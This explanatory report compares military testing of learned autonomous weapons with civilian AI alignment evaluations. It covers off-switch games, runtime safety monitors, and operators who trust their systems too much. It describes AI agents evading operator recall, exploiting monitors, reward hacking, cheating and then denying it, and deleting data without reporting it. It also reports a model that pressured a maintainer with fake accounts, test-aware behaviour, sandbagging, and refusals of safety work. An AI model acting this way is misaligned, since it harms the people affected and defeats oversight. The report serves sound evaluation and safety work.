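The case for waiting weakens as the operator makes more mistakes. If the operator decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the person is an attacker, waiting is worth 7 − 13e points and is the best choice until the error rate reaches about 46%. But a drone that is 99% sure it sees an attacker expects 9.7 points from attacking and 9.9 − 10.1e from waiting, so waiting is better only if the operator is wrong less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Designers can't solve this by making a robot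 as uncertain as possible, because the robot would be of little use.

Later work has confirmed parts of the argument and weakened others. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

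The criticism most relevant to weapons is that an AI with private information may do better by sometimes acting alone, even if the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves this. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The best policy that always waits for approval scores 1 point on average, while running the less risky type of code at once and asking only about the other scores 1.75. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

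A similar case is a drone with an infrared camera whose operator sees only ordinary video. If the drone acts without the operator, it may be trying to raise its score or using information the operator lacks, and testers need to know which. The actual guard drone has a fixed reward and no uncertainty about it, so the argument for deference doesn't apply to it.

### What testers check now

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate how usable a system is, how quickly it responds to its user, and how good the user's instructions are. They must also assess whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, but these checks would suit the guard drone because they don't depend on how its controller learned.

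A recall can come too late even when the button, the display and the radio all work. Suppose the drone turns toward a delivery crew and will fire after 9 seconds. The operator takes 5 seconds to notice, 3 to decide and 1 to press the recall button, and the drone needs another 2 to receive the command and break off. That adds up to 11 seconds, so the recall comes 2 seconds too late. Testers can find this problem by running the scene with typical soldiers and a stopwatch. The service can then fix it with a clearer display, a longer wait before firing or an automatic override.

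The methods for such tests are still developing. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2025 that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together were "not yet comprehensive or mature".

A recall test can also miss a drone that is out of contact behind a hill, because testers usually send the command when the drone is in contact. Suppose operators try to recall the drone 60 times in ordinary use. Only 42 recalls arrive, and the drone obeys them all. Its compliance is 100%, but the operators succeeded in recalling it only 70% of the time. Testers should report both figures.

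The operator also decides based on what the drone sends. If training rewarded the drone for getting requests approved, it may have learned to send requests that are more likely to be approved, whether or not they show the situation fairly. Testers can check for this by showing a second group of operators the full recordings and counting how often they would have decided differently.

### Changing the operator and keeping the drone

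A test for circumvention should keep the terrain, weather and intruders the same and vary the radio link to the operator and how often the operator vetoes requests. Testers could run the guard drone with a normal link, with a link delayed by 10 seconds, and with no link. With the normal and delayed links, the operator could veto either 5% or 60% of requests. Running each of these five conditions for 60 simulated nights would take 300 simulated nights. Testers could check the results over a few nights with real soldiers and a real radio.

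In each condition, they would record how long the drone spends out of contact, how many recalls reach it, and how often it acts before getting an answer. Here are some invented results for the share of flying time spent out of contact:

| Condition | Drone with a faulty antenna | Drone that learned to avoid recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Normal link, 5% vetoes | 20% | 6% |
| Normal link, 60% vetoes | 20% | 31% |
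| Normal link, 60% vetoes, no intruders left to catch | 20% | 5% |

Only the second drone's time out of contact depends on the veto rate and on whether there are points left to earn.

Because the drone's parameters are frozen, the controller can respond to the veto rate only if its inputs give some sign of that rate, such as a record of recent refusals. Without such an input, it will behave the same way under a strict operator and a lenient one, even if training taught it to avoid both. In that case, testers would need the developer to train new copies that differ only in the simulated operator's veto rate. With veto rates of 0%, 30% and 60%, the incentive not to wait is 0, 3 and 6 points, respectively. If copies trained with more vetoes spend more time behind the hill, the vetoes are the likely cause. The contract would have to cover this retraining.

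A system can behave differently across test conditions without working around its operator. A drone that flies home when it loses the link may be following a hand-written rule, and one that acts after a 10-second delay may have permission to do so. Testers can allow for this by flying a simple scripted controller with the same rules through the same conditions, then explaining only the differences between the two controllers' behavior.

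### The operators who trusted the Patriot

Some language-model agents have weakened the monitoring placed on them, but there appears to be no confirmed public case of a military controller working around its operator. The danger that operators will trust the system too much is better documented.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets. On March 23 a battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. On April 2 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar, but no one was killed.

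The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery was working without its usual links to headquarters, and the crew's training had concentrated on recognizing threats, with too little attention to false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Relying on automation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

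Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, with roughly one shoot-down for every 20,000. Even under identical conditions, a test with 300 friendly flights would have had only about a 1.5% chance of producing a shoot-down.

Testers can learn more by deliberately having the system make wrong requests. Suppose the guard drone sends its operator 200 requests, 20 of which are to attack delivery crews. An operator who vetoes 18 of those 20 is exercising control, but one who vetoes only 4 is mostly approving whatever the drone requests. Testers should repeat the exercise late in a long shift, and again after a week of correct requests, because operators grow to trust a system while it performs well.

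The test for circumvention can't replace this one. If the operator in training approved every request immediately, the controller earned 10 points whether or not it waited, so it had nothing to gain by avoiding the operator. Such a drone could pass every comparison in the circumvention test, but an equally trusting operator at the base would still approve an attack on the delivery crew.

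## Can automatic safety limits contain a fault that testing missed?

Automatic limits can contain a fault that testing missed only if the fault makes the system cross a line that a computer can measure, such as a map boundary or a minimum altitude. If the guard drone attacks a delivery crew at a gate where it is allowed to fire, it crosses no such line, so the limits don't stop it.

In runtime assurance, a simple, checkable monitor watches a complex controller during operation and overrides it when a safety limit is near. While a human operator grows more trusting after a week of good behavior, the monitor keeps applying the same checks.

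### How the monitor takes over

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on the method, describe a common design that works like this:

1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command. In the guard drone, this is the learned controller.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the drone.
3. If the drone could still stay within its limits afterward, the command goes through unchanged.
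4. Otherwise a backup controller takes over with a simple maneuver, such as braking or turning away.

The prediction is necessary because a system can be within a limit but already certain to break it. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet, but no driver could stop in time. Engineers therefore write a function h(x), where x is the system's state, such as its position and speed. The function is at or above 0 only in states from which the system can still stay within the limit, and those states form the safe set.

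Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a boundary 500 meters away and can brake at 8 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 8) meters to stop, so

h = 500 − v²/16.

At 80 m/s and 500 meters from the boundary, the vehicle needs 400 meters to stop, so the margin h is 100 meters. At 90 m/s it needs 506 meters, so h is about −6 meters and the vehicle is already too fast to stop in time.

For most aircraft, h is too complicated to write as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver repeatedly during flight and check that the simulated path stays within the limits. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does this with a human pilot as the primary controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The system rolled the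 jet level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The method is useful for learned controllers because it works without information about why the primary controller failed, just as it did with the pilot.

A monitor that intervenes too readily is also dangerous, because people switch it off. The F-16 engineers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, then used the results to decide how late the system should act. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

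### Replacing a command or adjusting it

A switching monitor replaces the controller's command completely, but only at the last moment, while a filter intervenes earlier and changes the command as little as possible. In its usual form, the filter considers only commands u that keep h from falling too fast and selects the one closest to the desired command by minimizing |u − u_desired|².

In the example, the vehicle at 80 m/s has h = 100 meters. If it doesn't brake, h falls by 80 meters a second. Suppose the engineers let h fall by at most 40% of its value per second, which is 40 meters a second here. Each 1 m/s² of braking slows the fall by 10 meters a second, so the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more, which is half its maximum. If the controller commands no braking, the filter applies 4 m/s². If it commands 5 m/s², the filter doesn't change the command. A switching monitor would do nothing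 yet and would later brake at the full 8 m/s².

Filters give a smoother ride but generally need more computing power. They also make testing harder, because the vehicle's path reflects both the controller's command and the filter's changes to it. Testers should record the command before and after filtering, or they may credit the controller with safe behavior that the filter produced.

### Flights in the X-62A

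The best flight evidence comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flew the AI dogfights. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 with a system that blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. A human pilot tried to break the limits. These included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross).

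The system completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft inside the geofence and altitude limits. But the load on the aircraft slightly exceeded the 4 g limit, because the engineers' model of the controls was simpler than the real controls. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues stress that the safety guarantee depends on the model.

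An error in the monitor's model can let the vehicle cross the boundary. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example can brake at only 7 m/s², perhaps because of a heavier load. At 89.4 m/s, the monitor calculates that the vehicle can just stop in 500 meters, but it actually needs 571. Engineers can allow for this by assuming braking of only 6 m/s². This adds safety but reduces performance, because the vehicle may then approach no faster than 77 m/s from the same distance.

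A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good test of the monitor, because it treats a bad command the same way whoever sends it. But there is less evidence from tests with learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested whether a filter could steer a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft while a network trained with reinforcement learning was flying it.

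*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight test with a similar network. The test plan had three layers of protection: a filter to prevent collisions and geofence violations, the aircraft's own safety trips to cut off the experimental software, and a safety pilot who could take over at any time. An armed guard drone has no pilot aboard to handle hazards that the engineers forgot to cover in the first two layers.

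### Controllers that come to depend on the monitor

Engineers sometimes also run the monitor during training so that the controller can learn without crashing. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines whether controllers trained this way come to depend on the monitor. The researchers trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using 88 configurations with 10 random starting points each. They then tested the trained agents with the monitor on and off.

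Agents trained with a safety monitor sometimes come to depend on it. In a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained under one kind of switching monitor docked in 92% of trials with it on and 34% with it off. When training included a small penalty for each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version, penalized agents did about as well without the monitor (92%) as with it (89%). Agents with identical training setups differed by chance, so a controller that works without the monitor is only weak evidence that a retrained version will too.

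A success rate can also hide the problem. These results are for two-dimensional docking under another switching monitor, with the monitor off in the final test:

| How the agents trained | Docked | Average steps per trial | Steps that broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 47% | 261 | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for breaking limits | 68% | 759 | 1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 83% | 230 | 155 |
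| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 89% | 703 | 1 |
| Monitor's commands recorded as the agent's own | 0% | 18 | 18 |

The agents in the third row docked almost as often as they did with the monitor on (85%), so by that measure they didn't depend on it. But they broke the limits, which mostly concerned approach speed, in two thirds of their steps. The agents in the first row, which had never trained with a monitor, broke them in about half. The missing penalty therefore explains most of the speeding. The monitor kept the third group safe in training but gave it no reason to slow down.

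In the worst case, shown in the last row, the monitor intervened in practically every step and the agents still never docked. Pendulum agents trained with the same method and algorithm kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps when the monitor was on, with about 28 interventions per run, but lasted only 65 steps on average without it. The way engineers record an override affects what the controller learns, as it does with an operator's vetoes.

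These were small networks doing simple tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to a drone. Hamilton and colleagues found that a well-designed reward generally mattered more than the monitor. If training needs a monitor, they recommend penalizing the network when the monitor intervenes.

Relying on a monitor can be a reasonable tradeoff if the fielded system will always have a working one. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to choose how long to wait between commands, since longer waits save communication. With the monitor and its penalty, a simulated quadcopter could wait an average of 0.281 seconds, compared with 0.222 seconds and less steady flight without them. A military program that relied on such a monitor would have to show that it still works after battle damage or when GPS fails.

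### When an override raises the score

A controller can exploit a monitor as well as depend on it. Suppose the guard drone earns 10 points for an interception and is chasing an intruder toward the geofence. If the drone brakes early, the intruder escapes 30% of the time, so the drone averages 7 points. If it keeps going until the monitor brakes at the last moment, the intruder escapes only 10% of the time, and the drone averages 9. Training therefore favors flying at the limit and leaving the braking to the monitor.

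A penalty of more than 2 points per intervention reverses that choice, but a large penalty can create another fault. If gusts trigger the monitor in half of careful chases, a penalty of 20 points makes a careful chase worth 7 − 10 = −3 points on average. The drone would then learn not to chase intruders near the boundary.

The monitor could even help the drone avoid being recalled by its operator. Some monitors keep control for a while after taking over. Suppose the backup controller ignores the radio for 20 seconds to avoid interruptions during the recovery. A main controller that gains from missing recalls could learn to trigger the monitor whenever a recall is likely. This case is hypothetical, and designers can prevent it by making the backup controller obey the operator. The F-16 system is already required to let the pilot interrupt a recovery.

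Testers can look for both problems by running the controller in simulation with the monitor off, and by counting interventions when it is on. A report of "no boundary violations in 300 nights" is less reassuring about the controller if the monitor intervened 40 times a night. Where the monitor intervenes is also evidence of what the controller is pursuing. If most interventions happen where a road passes the base, the drone may be trying to follow headlights.

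### Which instructions can become limits?

For the guard drone, some instructions are much easier to write as safe sets than others:

| Instruction | Can engineers write it as a limit? |
|---|---|
| Stay over the base and above 50 meters | Yes, from position and speed |
| Don't collide with other aircraft | Yes, if sensors detect them in time |
| Stay in radio contact | Largely, from signal strength and a map of the terrain |
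| Visit every part of the fence every 10 minutes | Yes, with a clock for each part |
| Attack only the intended target | Only if a computer can reliably recognize it |
| Act as the commander intends | No |

The radio limit would stop the drone from hiding behind the hill, though an enemy could trigger it by jamming the link. The visiting rule would prevent both the ambush and the fixation on the north gate if the backup controller can fly the patrol. So limits can restrict how a system pursues its goal, as well as where and how high it flies. But the engineers thought of these two limits because they already knew about the faults. And if they added enough rules of this kind, they would be writing the patrol by hand and leaving little for the learned controller to decide.

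A monitor would have more difficulty checking that the drone is firing at the intended target. It could permit fire only at people whom the drone's vision component identifies as intruders. But a quarter of that component's flags were wrong in the earlier test, and the monitor would have approved all of those mistakes. The monitor would also depend on a learned network, so it would lose the simplicity that made it trustworthy. Better vision would help only up to a point, because an attacker and a delivery worker may look the same, and the difference may be that the base commander arranged the delivery by telephone that afternoon.

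In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomy, which lets testers try riskier maneuvers. It warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The runtime monitor also makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs its own verification and validation. According to the guidebook, the method ensures ethical deployment by enforcing predefined constraints. That claim is too strong, because an attack on the delivery crew would not violate any of the drone's constraints on position, speed or altitude.

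Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground might cross a geofence while it recovers. Someone has to decide before the flight whether that is acceptable, based on what lies beyond the geofence.

### Checkpoints in the Pentagon's safety precepts

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends a broader version of the same idea, which it calls a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or software reviews the autonomous system's planned behavior and can block it. Checkpoint software always gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers can verify it even when they can't verify the system it checks.

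The guide recommends that programs consider checkpoints when people cannot approve or supervise a safety-significant function. These checkpoints would limit how long the function runs, where it runs and how it affects the vehicle's motion. Before the guard drone chased an intruder, a checkpoint might confirm that the chase would last less than five minutes, stay over the base and keep below a set speed. These limits are easy to calculate, but the attack on the delivery crew would satisfy all of them.

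The guide does cover the wider problem. It lists "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes unintended harm to complete its mission, as one of the challenges of autonomy. That describes several of the guard drone's faults fairly well. The guide also recommends that systems engage only targets an authorized human has predefined, minimize the chance of firing on unintended ones, and not allow anyone or anything to subvert an authorized human's command.

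These precepts state the right goals but leave the method to each program, which may depart from the precepts if it documents its reasons. Defining a target in advance works well for an enemy radar with a known signal, since software can compare a detected signal with the known one. "Anyone attacking the base" is also a definition written in advance, but software can't reliably check whether someone fits it. A person would therefore have to check the guard drone's targets, and that person might approve whatever the drone requests.

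### Is it enough to contain the controller?

Hobbs and colleagues point out that an assured monitor keeps a system within its limits whatever the primary controller does. Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the controller, which would be a great advantage for a counter-drone system that changes every week. Some engineers might conclude that nobody needs to know what a controller is pursuing if a verified monitor surrounds it, and the mathematics gives this view some support.

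One way to judge the argument is to assume that the controller has the worst possible objective and ask how much harm it could do without crossing a limit. An unarmed drone over an empty test range might only waste a flight, in which case containment is enough. A guard drone with six missiles and permission to fire anywhere on the base could make six wrongful attacks. A limit on the number of attacks, like the one in the UN draft, would reduce that number. But no limit on position or firing would prevent the drone from doing nothing while intruders loot the buildings.

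Tighter limits reduce this remaining harm, but they also reduce what the weapon can do. A drone that is never allowed to fire cannot attack a delivery crew, but it cannot stop an attacker either. An armed force that wants the weapon to choose its own targets has to leave some dangerous actions inside the safe set, and the controller's objective determines how the drone uses them. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller's safety, not replace it.

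Knowing the objective also helps engineers choose the limits. For a drone that flies toward lights, they would draw a no-fire zone around every sentry post.

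## How do civilian alignment evaluations compare?

AI companies and government institutes search directly for unintended aims, which military testers rarely do, but military testers use more realistic conditions and have more formal independence from the developer. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, not how capable it is. Most of these evaluations concern large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Developers call such a model an agent when it can also run programs, search the web or send messages to complete a task.

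### Tasks with a shortcut

Evaluators can give an agent an ordinary task with a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, then count how often the agent takes it. Gray Swan, a security company, has run such a test for reward hacking on 20 models as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

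| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Only the largest gaps are convincing. The margin of error for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, much as the guard drone's testers should keep their door-sensor count from its developers.

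Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks but only 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific piece of working software. Every model cheated on at least three tasks. On one task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. A test of a guard drone has the same weakness if the drone's own camera counts the intruders, because the system under test produces the evidence used to grade it.

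The drone learned its ambush over thousands of training episodes, and its frozen controller can't invent a new exploit. A language model inspects its surroundings and changes its plan as it works, so it can find an exploit in the middle of a task. In 51 cheating runs where Huang and colleagues could identify the first sign of gaming, it typically appeared 71% of the way through. An evaluator who cuts runs short to save money could therefore miss most of the cheating.

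Evaluators also have to recognize cheating. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues allowed the models to cheat, then showed the finished code and reported scores to a panel of three language models. The panel missed 33 of 505 confirmed cheats and flagged none of 102 honest submissions. In a third experiment, the agents had up to five rounds to get past the panel. They succeeded on 40.5% of the model-task pairs when they saw the panel's reasons and their own earlier attempts, compared with 20.3% when they learned only that the panel had rejected their work.

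Military testers face a similar problem when they report a failure to a contractor. If they explain which night a drone failed and how they noticed, the contractor can retrain it until it passes that night's test, and the underlying fault may remain. Contractors need these details to fix the fault, so testers should share them but hold back other scenarios for the final check.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a known shortcut in each coding task so that software can record whether the agent used it. This removes the need for a judge, but it measures only the kinds of shortcuts that someone planted.

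### Reading the transcripts

Language-model agents leave transcripts of their actions and often of the reasoning they wrote before acting. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used an automated tool to search old transcripts for cheating. One type was "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it would not have in the real situation. People checked every successful cheat that NIST (2025) reported, but the agency warned that its tool might have missed others. It encouraged other evaluators to run similar searches and share what they find.

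These searches can be very large. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but it later discovered that it had missed a relevant set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the scan that followed, which checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

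No military test program is likely to have records on this scale for a controller, and a controller doesn't produce a written record of its reasoning. But the search used one Claude model to review the work of other Claude models, so the reviewer will miss any action that both it and the model under review tend to treat as acceptable.

A record of what a model did is more reliable than the model's own account. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

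Evaluators also create situations where a model could do serious harm without an obvious reward for it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set up four models as coding assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no cases, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety work. Refusal isn't sabotage, but it leaves testers no work to inspect.

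### Audits of planted objectives

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the known biases of the program that scored its answers. The three teams that could study the training data and the model's internal workings uncovered the objective, while a fourth that could only send the model questions and read its replies did not. This is good evidence that military contracts should require access to training methods, although a single game with four teams can't show how much each kind of access contributed.

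Success also depends on what the auditors are looking for. In an auditing game that AISI published in December 2025, auditors tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

### Replaying the July incident

The most detailed recent investigation concerns an accident during a routine test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during the test on July 28, 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An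 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found no real-world harm.

Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. The testers also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because they thought alignment training made that instruction unnecessary. These mistakes help explain why the model looked for another way to complete the task, but not why it chose to attack a stranger.

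The model may have thought the stranger was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this by rebuilding the situation in a simulation and varying it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. If this belief fully explained the attacks, the model should have attacked less when the instructions identified the target as a real, unrelated person, but AISI (2026) found that it didn't. When asked separately, the model often answered that an attack would harm real people.

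Civilian alignment evaluations use the same method as the guard drone test with the lamp on a pole. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar patterns in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning includes the possibility that the situation is simulated.

After the incident, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. To do this safely, the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the entire scenario, including the results of the agent's commands. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). However, a model may detect that such a scenario is simulated.

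### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. It undermines an evaluation if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of tasks when it takes them to be real, but in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluation runs, the evaluators will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If it never suspects a test in real use, the true rate there is 10%, more than three times as high.

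In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide clues about its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers then suppressed the internal representations that they associated with recognizing a test, and misbehavior increased in some cases. Evaluators can't always prevent a model from recognizing a test, but as this experiment shows, they can sometimes use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check whether that recognition affects its behavior.

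In replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

A small controller has no concept of a test, but it could show a simpler version of this behavior by responding to simulator artifacts, which are features that don't exist in the real world. For example, engineers might train the guard drone in two simulators. The official simulator, which testers will use later, happens to round wind speeds to whole numbers, and it deducts 50 points for spending a night behind the hangar. The engineers' own simulator has no such penalty.

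| Wind readings in training | Reward for patrolling | Reward for the ambush | What the drone learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers (official simulator) | 12 | 47 − 50 = −3 | Patrol |
| Decimals (engineers' simulator) | 12 | 47 | Ambush |

The drone passes every official test. On its first night at the base, it waits behind the hangar because the decimal readings from its real wind sensor let it distinguish deployment from testing. Langlois and Everitt's experiments produced a similar result, with agents that behaved properly in a simulated check but exploited the reward in the real task.

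The risk is smaller if the engineers use only one simulator. Every training episode then has rounded wind speeds, so training never rewards the drone for behaving differently when they aren't rounded. Its behavior could still change with unrounded wind speeds, but only by accident.

Testers can check for this fault by rounding the wind readings on a real flight and adding decimals in the simulator. To find artifacts they haven't noticed, they could train a simple classifier to tell real flights from simulated ones using recorded sensor data. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the controller has enough information to tell them apart too, and testers can vary the features the classifier relies on. This is easier than making a test convincing to a language model, which can draw on almost anything it has read about how evaluators work.

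### How good is the civilian evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic answer. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and strategic deception. Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of it and would apply to real use.

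They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Six of the eight properties, including the three just named, got the same rating. No study scored high on how well its results carry over to real use.

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the systems in Gray Swan's table. It also rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible. The agent that worked out it was at AISI is newer evidence against that rating. The July incident partly addresses the criticism about realism, because the targets were real people. But that realism was accidental, and no responsible evaluator would repeat the test on strangers.

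Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Military testers have long accepted a similar limit. They can't expose a real delivery crew to an armed drone to see whether it attacks, so they use mannequins or simulated weapons and debate how much the substitution affects the results.

### The two practices side by side

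| | Civilian evaluations of language models | Military testing of autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Aims and conduct as well as ability | Mission performance, safety and suitability |
| Access to training and reward | Full for the company, limited for outsiders | Whatever the contract provides |
| Search for intent | Direct, through planted shortcuts, transcripts, audits and internal evidence | A duty to analyze emergent behavior, with no specific method for objectives |
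| Realism | Mostly simulated tasks | Simulation first, then real equipment, trained users and realistic threats |
| Independence | Companies test their own models, and outsiders mostly rely on their cooperation | Government testers, with a separate office overseeing major programs |
| Power to stop a release | The company's leaders | The official who approves each phase, and senior reviewers for some weapons |
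| Monitoring afterward | Automated searches of transcripts | A duty on the service to watch for changes, with few public results |

Civilian evaluators are clearly better at asking what a system is trying to do. An evaluator who had seen Gray Swan's storage task would probably ask whether the guard drone could raise its score while making the base less safe, a question Pentagon rules don't require military testers to ask.

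Military testers create more realistic tests than civilian alignment evaluators do, and they are better at measuring how a system performs with the people who will use it. They also have to define the mission and operating conditions before the test. Many alignment evaluations use tasks that no customer assigned, so it is hard to estimate from, for example, a 4% cheating rate how many harmful events would occur in real use.

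Independence is more mixed. The Department of Defense wrote its guidebook on autonomous systems mainly for independent government test teams, whose jobs don't depend on selling the system. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Buyers should know about those sales, though they don't make Gray Swan's results wrong. The Pentagon's advantage in independence has shrunk because of recent cuts to its operational test office.

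In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). There appears to be no public case in which the Pentagon held back a weapon because its learned controller pursued the wrong objective.

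But OpenAI made that decision about its own product and could have decided otherwise. GPT-6 Astra came out even though AISI had found more unsanctioned attacks than in earlier models. A military official who must approve each phase has firmer authority, which a program manager can't simply overrule. But the official sees the evidence that the test program was designed to produce, and would have no reason to stop a drone if no one had tested its objective. The best arrangement would combine the civilian tests with the military approval.

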